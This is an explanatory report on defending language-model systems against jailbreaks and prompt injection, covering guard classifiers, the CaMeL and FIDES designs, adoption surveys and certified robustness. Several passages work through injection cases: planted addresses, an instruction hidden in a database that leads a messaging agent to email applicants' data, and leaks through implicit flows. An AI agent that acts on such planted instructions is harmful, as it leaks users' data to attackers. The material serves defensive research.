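In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that its automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic has used the name "Constitutional Classifiers" for several versions, so this does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's results for the final system. But it shows that automated attackers can break classifiers of this kind in deployed products.

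A July test had a very different outcome. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI used a sample of common attacks and warns that passing does not guarantee security. The test therefore distinguishes weak safeguards from stronger ones, but it can't show how well the stronger ones would resist an attack designed for them.

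Better safeguards seem to make attackers work harder. Computer Weekly reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations, although they could still bypass every system they tested. Their findings also help developers repair the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how a universal jailbreak found by government testers led the company to rework its safeguards instead of just patching that attack.

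A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak also depends on what counts as universal. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a jailbreak. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic classified the jailbreak as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and continued to say that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. In a proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic acknowledges that no agreed framework exists for describing their severity.

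智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's results, compares human testers with Anvil, the company's automated attacker built on Claude. People in one bounty programme spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on a classifier for biological weapons. They found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 biology tests and matched them in the other. The report includes no outside confirmation of these figures, but if they are right, the human testers missed most of the serious weaknesses in 430 hours of work.

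## Guarantees from system design: limiting what an attacked model can do

Adversarial training, jailbreak classifiers and certificates are all meant to make a model, or a filter beside it, respond correctly under attack. A developer can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. The guarantee covers the system rather than the model, and can hold even if every injection fools the model.

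Programmers dealt with an older problem, SQL injection, in this way. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a careless program pastes them into its query. Programmers began to set the structure of the query first and insert the user's text afterwards, so the database could no longer treat the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the solution was not better detection of malicious input. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

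### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a leading design of this kind, in 2025. It builds on a proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

1. A planner, the first model, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees untrusted text.
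2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an email or document, a reader, the second model, extracts it. The reader has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a date.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.
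5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Policies are Python functions that someone has written in advance.

### A planted address

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the quarterly report to Dana, whose address is in the project notes. The planner has not seen the notes, but it can still write the program:

```
notes = read_file("project notes")
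address = ask_reader("Find Dana's email address", notes)
report = read_file("quarterly report")
send_email(address, report)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes has replaced Dana's address with their own. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted. The reader looks for Dana's address and returns the planted one, so the attack has fooled the model. The interpreter stores this address under the name "address", tagged as coming from the notes. It then loads the report, whose tag allows only the finance team to read it.

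Before the last line runs, the policy compares the tags and denies the call, because the recipient's address comes from an untrusted document and is not on the report's list of readers. The system can stop there, or show the user the address and let them decide whether to send the report anyway.

Other injections would fail earlier. If the notes contained an order to delete the user's files, the reader could not carry it out, and the program has no step that deletes anything. If the user had typed Dana's address into the request, the program would have used that address.

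The tags record only where an address came from, so the same policy would block sending to Dana's real address if it came from the notes and she was not on the list. If the system asks the user for approval and the user approves the planted address without looking closely, the attacker gets the report.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, can reject such a program before any of it runs, which avoids running steps that lead to a refusal. It lists the program's possible sequences of steps and checks them against rules, such as one requiring a message's recipient to come from a trusted source. It can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as closing every incident ticket that the agent opens. CaMeL's policies can't express these rules naturally because they check one call at a time.

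### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the central property control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may decide which branch of an "if" statement runs, but it cannot add a step. CaMeL also guarantees that every tool call complies with the policies.

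Control-flow integrity alone would not have protected the report, because the attacker changed the recipient without changing the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also notes that separating the two models may not prevent an attacker from manipulating the data.

Both guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- The user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.
- The tags correctly identify the untrusted sources.
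- The interpreter tracks every value, and the attacker cannot tamper with it.
- The policies forbid the actions that would do harm.

None of these designs requires the model that reads the attacker's text to resist attacks. The guarantee holds for text of any content and length, however many times the attacker tries. By contrast, Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker's success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred.

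But CaMeL's guarantee is an argument from its design, not a theorem. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in how it tracks secrets. The first resembles this program, which should not reveal anything about a secret bank balance:

```
rich = True
check = True
if balance > threshold: check = False
if check: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider", "rich!")
```

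The interpreter marks a variable as secret only if a line that changes it runs. When the balance is high, "check" becomes false and is marked secret. The fourth line then changes nothing, so "rich" stays true and unmarked, and the program sends the email. When the balance is low, it sends no email, so the outsider learns whether the balance is high or low. An attacker can't simply insert this program, because the planner writes it from the user's request, but the guarantee should hold for any program the planner might write.

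The second leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that retries failed programs. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether a policy blocked an attempt, and can learn the whole secret over repeated attempts.

Garby and colleagues present a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that protected information cannot influence what an observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. The proof applies to the interpreter that calls the language model, which makes it the closest counterpart to a certificate for a whole agent. Their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks. The theorem covers only how labels spread, so a policy may still allow something that a benchmark counts as an attack.

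### Agents that call other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system of agents can violate control-flow integrity even when each agent satisfies it. They connected a coordinating agent to two others, one that reads a database and one that sends messages, and protected all three with CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address as well.

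The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as data and followed their plans. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treats such requests as coming from a trusted user. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction and added an email to its program.

Under mild assumptions, the researchers proved that this weakness exists in every hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, that divides the tools among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL.

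GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of this protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed.

### The price in completed tasks and computation

In the latest CaMeL results that Narisetty and colleagues report, an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, the highest token overhead of the defences that *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares.

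Other researchers have measured much larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL's released code to its own tests. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The choice of model or the adaptation may explain part of the difference. Garby and colleagues also report that switching on CaMeL's policies halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

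The losses arise partly because the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output first and adjust. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output format. Even with these descriptions, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points in a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

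### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan step by step instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES uses information-flow control, which means it labels data and restricts where that data may go. Each piece of data has one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality, and combined data takes the stricter label of each kind.

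Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the second label with an email assistant. Alex's assistant reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see, and another that only Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a reply based on both, so the assistant may not send it to Marco on its own. This prevents an accidental leak even without an attack.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model examine it. For example, the isolated model can return a yes-or-no answer on whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may allow the planning model to act on that answer because an attacker could control only one bit of information through it.

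Costa and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the agent loop satisfies explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly to places the attacker can observe. The attacker may still infer something about that data from which tools the agent calls. Blocking these indirect leaks would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read a secret.

In tests with GPT-4o and a fixed AgentDojo attack, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policies. With policies, none succeeded against either. FIDES's advantage is therefore that it usually completes more tasks under the same policies:

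| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on data the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four suites. The ordinary agent completed 42% under policies and 84% without them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

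### Attacks and tasks outside the guarantee

Neither design prevents false content in an answer. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the isolated model return an empty summary. An attacker could also change a sales figure, and the assistant would report the false figure to the user without breaking any rule.

These designs restrict open-ended tasks most because the right steps depend on untrusted text. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who acknowledge that their designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

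The threat model excludes malicious users. The planner trusts the user's words, so these designs do nothing against someone who asks a chatbot for weapon-making instructions. An honest user can also weaken the protection by pasting a stranger's text into a request, because the planner then trusts that text too.

Someone also has to write the policies and label the data. Policies that are too loose let harmful actions through, while overly strict ones trigger so many approval requests that people start to approve them without reading.

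It is also unclear how well these systems withstand attackers who know the rules, because most tests have used fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one handwritten attack template and caution that an optimized attack might succeed more often.

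### Deterministic controls in products in 2026

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental option in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the announcement's example, an agent that handles bug reports on GitHub reads one with a hidden instruction to publish a file of passwords. The agent may be fooled into opening the file, but the file's contents carry the label "private". The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

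The example also shows that such labels can be coarse. The agent can read files so that it can quote relevant code in its comments, but the tool labels every file private, so even a harmless quotation would need approval.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, has an experimental version of the same controls, which users must switch on. Microsoft says this version does not yet cover all tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its repositories can also supply labels on request. The server labels everything from private repositories as trusted, so the controls would treat an injection planted there as trusted.

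These products use the idea behind FIDES, but its proof does not apply to them. The proof assumes that labels are correct, whereas Agent Framework treats a tool's data as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label the tool. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse this default.

Google uses deterministic controls in Workspace with Gemini, its assistant for email and documents. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation, link sanitization and rules on which tools can be used in sequence. A central policy engine applies these controls, and engineers can update the engine faster than they can retrain a model. Google also uses trained filters and adversarial training of Gemini itself. Gavish does not mention CaMeL or claim any proof, and he writes that prompt injection is not a problem that can be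 solved once and then left alone.

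## What practitioners, standards and researchers say about adoption

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish descriptions of some of their defences. Most companies that use machine learning don't, so researchers have had to ask them.

### Surveys of companies

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports Microsoft researchers' interviews with 28 organisations. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and government. Organisations like these should have been the most likely to defend their models against attack in 2020.

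All 28 said that AI security mattered to their business, but 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only 5 of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

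The interviewers also asked which single attack would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones such as altered road signs, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. Certificates and PGD training both protect against adversarial examples, a threat that few of these organisations ranked first in 2020.

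Many security analysts also assumed that the popular machine-learning libraries had already been hardened against attack. Ten organisations rented their models from cloud services, and one respondent expected the provider to take care of robustness. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't report how the three organisations that secured their systems did so. They mention several free toolkits for attacking one's own model but describe formal verification of large commercial models as a direction for future research, so a developer starting in 2020 could test a model with attacks much more easily than verify it formally.

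Later surveys add only limited evidence. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. The researchers found no such link for a background in machine learning, but with 12 participants they could easily have missed one. They also cite an earlier study of 72 practitioners, which found low awareness because companies put functionality first. These findings are weak evidence about companies that now build AI agents.

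Grosse (2024), in a talk on *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, reports that practitioners who considered adversarial examples irrelevant said that they controlled who could reach the data, that the attack didn't apply to their use of the model, or that they doubted anyone would attempt it. Other researchers have tried to check this last claim.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

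Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The idea came from a research seminar where participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

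This evidence is useful, but the sample contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary. An attacker who had used gradients successfully could have made the detector confident that a page was harmless, and the experts would never have seen that page. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their second case, Facebook's spam detection, shows why access to a model's gradient may not help an attacker much. The system has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning contributes most. The verdict also arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell what triggered it. The spammer has to get past every layer,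 so fooling one network isn't enough.

The third case is a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. However, the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the hours people spend. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted human effort.

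Two other papers suggest the same. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers work less well against real cloud services than the published success rates of over 95% suggest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detectors, describes most defences against gradient attacks as using a lot of resources for little benefit. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no intruder is known to have used gradients, so it doesn't independently confirm that claim.

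If attackers really don't compute gradients, a company has little reason to certify its models or to use PGD training. This argument can explain why both stayed rare in spam and malware detection, but not why a company would prefer one over the other. It also applies poorly to chatbots, because any user can attempt a jailbreak and companies could see people attacking their products.

### Adversarial training and Gmail's malware filter

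*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) documents one case in which Google researchers tried something close to PGD-style training for an ordinary product, Gmail, and decided against it. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, so that it can send the file to the right malware scanner. The researchers found that changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases, and then looked for a fix.

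The adversarial training adapted the loop that Mądry and colleagues had used on photographs. Bytes can't be changed slightly the way colour values can, so the attack was a version of GCG that replaces one byte at a time, choosing the replacement that raises the loss most. It could change up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. The network trained on both the original and altered files.

This helped against small attacks, but when an attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, the success rate rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training used 10-byte attacks, which means 20,000 more misidentified files per million, and to below 90% when it used 15-byte attacks. Nasr and colleagues considered even a small loss serious in a service with so many users, pointed out that an attacker could train substitute models in the same way, and did not pursue the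 method further.

Nasr and colleagues computed their attacks on the public version of Magika, not on the private network they were training, so the experiment was not quite a test of PGD training. Their method matches the threat they had in mind, an attacker who practises on the public model. Computing the attacks on the private network as it trained might have made it more robust, but it would probably still have lost accuracy, since Mądry's own classifier lost eight points.

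Google deployed a different defence. Before the network reads a file, the system scrambles the bytes with a secret key, using a single round of AES encryption. An attacker who doesn't have the key can still train substitute models, but attacks that work on the substitutes rarely work on the real one. Even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The defence has no proof of robustness, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the system could still break it.

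The wider cycle of attacking a system, trying fixes and deploying a new model reached Gmail, but adversarial training was one of the fixes not chosen. This single case can't show whether makers of face-recognition, driver-assistance or fraud-detection products chose differently, but it does show that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs can rule out adversarial training, just as it can rule out certified training. Gemini and the GPT models differ because a chatbot seems to lose little by learning to ignore a stranger's commands.

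### What standards and the law ask for

A company might still use certificates if a customer or regulator demanded them, but none of the three documents that deal most directly with this question generally requires a certificate to sell a product.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is the most favourable to proofs because it is entirely about how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A company that follows it will try to prove properties of its network, but the standard is voluntary.

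The US standards institute NIST published a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* in 2025. It treats adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main kinds of defence against adversarial examples, and discusses the drawbacks of each. Certificates are therefore an accepted option on the same footing as adversarial training, though the document is guidance and requires neither.

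Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law and requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention certificates of robustness, and a provider could offer either a proof or the results of attack tests as evidence. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 15 has therefore had little chance to influence the choice of defences so far.

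When rules name a method, it tends to be an attack. Article 55 of the same law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that suppliers of critical software to the US government already had to have it red-teamed. No comparable rule requires proofs, and even in aviation, the joint work by Collins Aerospace and EASA is only a study.

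Cullen and colleagues add that general frameworks for managing security risk, such as ISO/IEC 27001, call for continuous monitoring from many angles. They think a small organisation might satisfy an auditor just by recording its certificates, but a larger one would have to work out what a certified radius means for the rest of its security. A radius of 2, for instance, is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary inputs are. Buyers can't easily compare certification methods, because the annual verification competition covers tools that compute bounds but not randomized smoothing.

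### A classifier that is certified everywhere

Researchers disagree about whether companies should want certificates. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet provide security and could even harm it, while Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates are worth pursuing and can end the contest between attackers and defenders.

Cullen and colleagues make their main point with a classifier that ignores its input. It always answers with the same class, and on noisy copies it gives that answer 75% of the time. With a noise level of σ = 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing gives every input the radius

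0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.5 × 0.674 ≈ 0.34

If a classifier always answers "cat" on CIFAR-10, every image receives a valid certificate, because no change to the image can alter the majority answer. The classifier still labels just one image in ten correctly.

The constant classifier's certified accuracy is therefore only 10%, which a test with labelled images would reveal. Even with labels, certified accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a classifier that calls every payment legitimate has a certified accuracy of 99.9% and catches no fraud.

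Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this. They consider a model that abstains unless it can certify the input. According to the theorem, if the model answers, the input is not an adversarial example, provided the attacker's change was no larger than the certified radius ε.

Both sides are right, because they make different assumptions and define "adversarial example" differently. In the theorem, an adversarial example is an input whose answer the attacker has changed. The constant classifier has none of those, though it is wrong nine times out of ten even without an attacker. The guarantee also covers only changes up to a fixed size, ε. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) reports that attackers who make larger changes can produce misclassified images that carry certificates of their own. Usually, nothing forces a company's attackers to stay within ε.

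### Whether certificates help the attacker

Cullen and colleagues also argue that a certificate can guide an attack, because the attacker can use it to rule out changes that are too small to work. For example, the two-number classifier from the start of the report, with weights (2, −1), has an ℓ∞ radius of 2/3 at the input (1, 0). An attacker who knows the right direction and tries changes of 0.1, 0.2 and so on fails six times before succeeding at 0.7, but can skip those six attempts after seeing the certificate.

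Certificates can help an attacker, but the attacker still has to make a change larger than the certified radius, so the guarantee holds. Cullen and colleagues propose showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would remove most of the problem, though an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates anyway. The risk is a good reason not to print the radius next to each answer, but it does little to justify abandoning certification.

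Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can make a model that abstains keep rejecting inputs or sending them to a person, as they can with randomized smoothing. This might only be a nuisance in a spam filter, but it could be dangerous in a car's vision system.

The third complaint is that the word "guarantee" may mislead. Cullen and colleagues fear that it will lead companies to neglect other protections, and call the likely result "security theater". They consider this very likely but do not claim to have observed it. So few certified products are in use that hardly any buyers could be misled yet. Still, the constant classifier shows how easily someone could advertise a valid but meaningless certificate.

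### Whether certificates end the contest

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers don't confine themselves to ℓp balls, but they defend the ℓp threat model as a minimum requirement. They argue that a model that fails when someone imperceptibly changes a few pixels isn't fit for critical uses, whatever else it can withstand. They add that methods for ℓp balls extend to some other changes. For example, a designer can describe every rotation of an image by its angle, and limit the angle instead of the pixel changes. No such description exists for all the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, or for all those that preserve a prompt's meaning.

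This argument is convincing for a network that has to be safe on its own, but few networks have to be. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that it remains unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision models in actual use. Facebook's filter can work even if none of its layers is robust on its own, and CaMeL is designed to limit harm even when the model reading an email has been fooled. If a system can be acceptably secure with a model that fails the ℓp test, the test is a useful measure of quality but not a minimum requirement for every product.

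The claim that certificates end the cycle of attack and repair is true in a narrow sense. A sound certificate from 2018 still holds today, while adaptive attacks have broken most of the empirical defences that researchers later re-examined. Mangal and colleagues also show what a certified accuracy measured on test images says about future ones. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, a figure of 35.8% on 10,000 images implies with 99.9% confidence that the true value is at least

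35.8% − √(ln 1000 / 20,000) ≈ 33.9%

No attack within the radius can reduce accuracy below that level if images of different classes are far enough apart.

The best certified accuracy that certified training achieves for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 is about 35.8%, for perturbations of up to 8/255. Nearly two-thirds of the images therefore have no guarantee, and an attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose one of those. The result also covers only inputs drawn from the same source as the test set. Most of the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined were unlike anything the detector had seen in training, rather than slightly altered versions of familiar pages, so a certificate covering small changes to familiar pages would not have stopped them.
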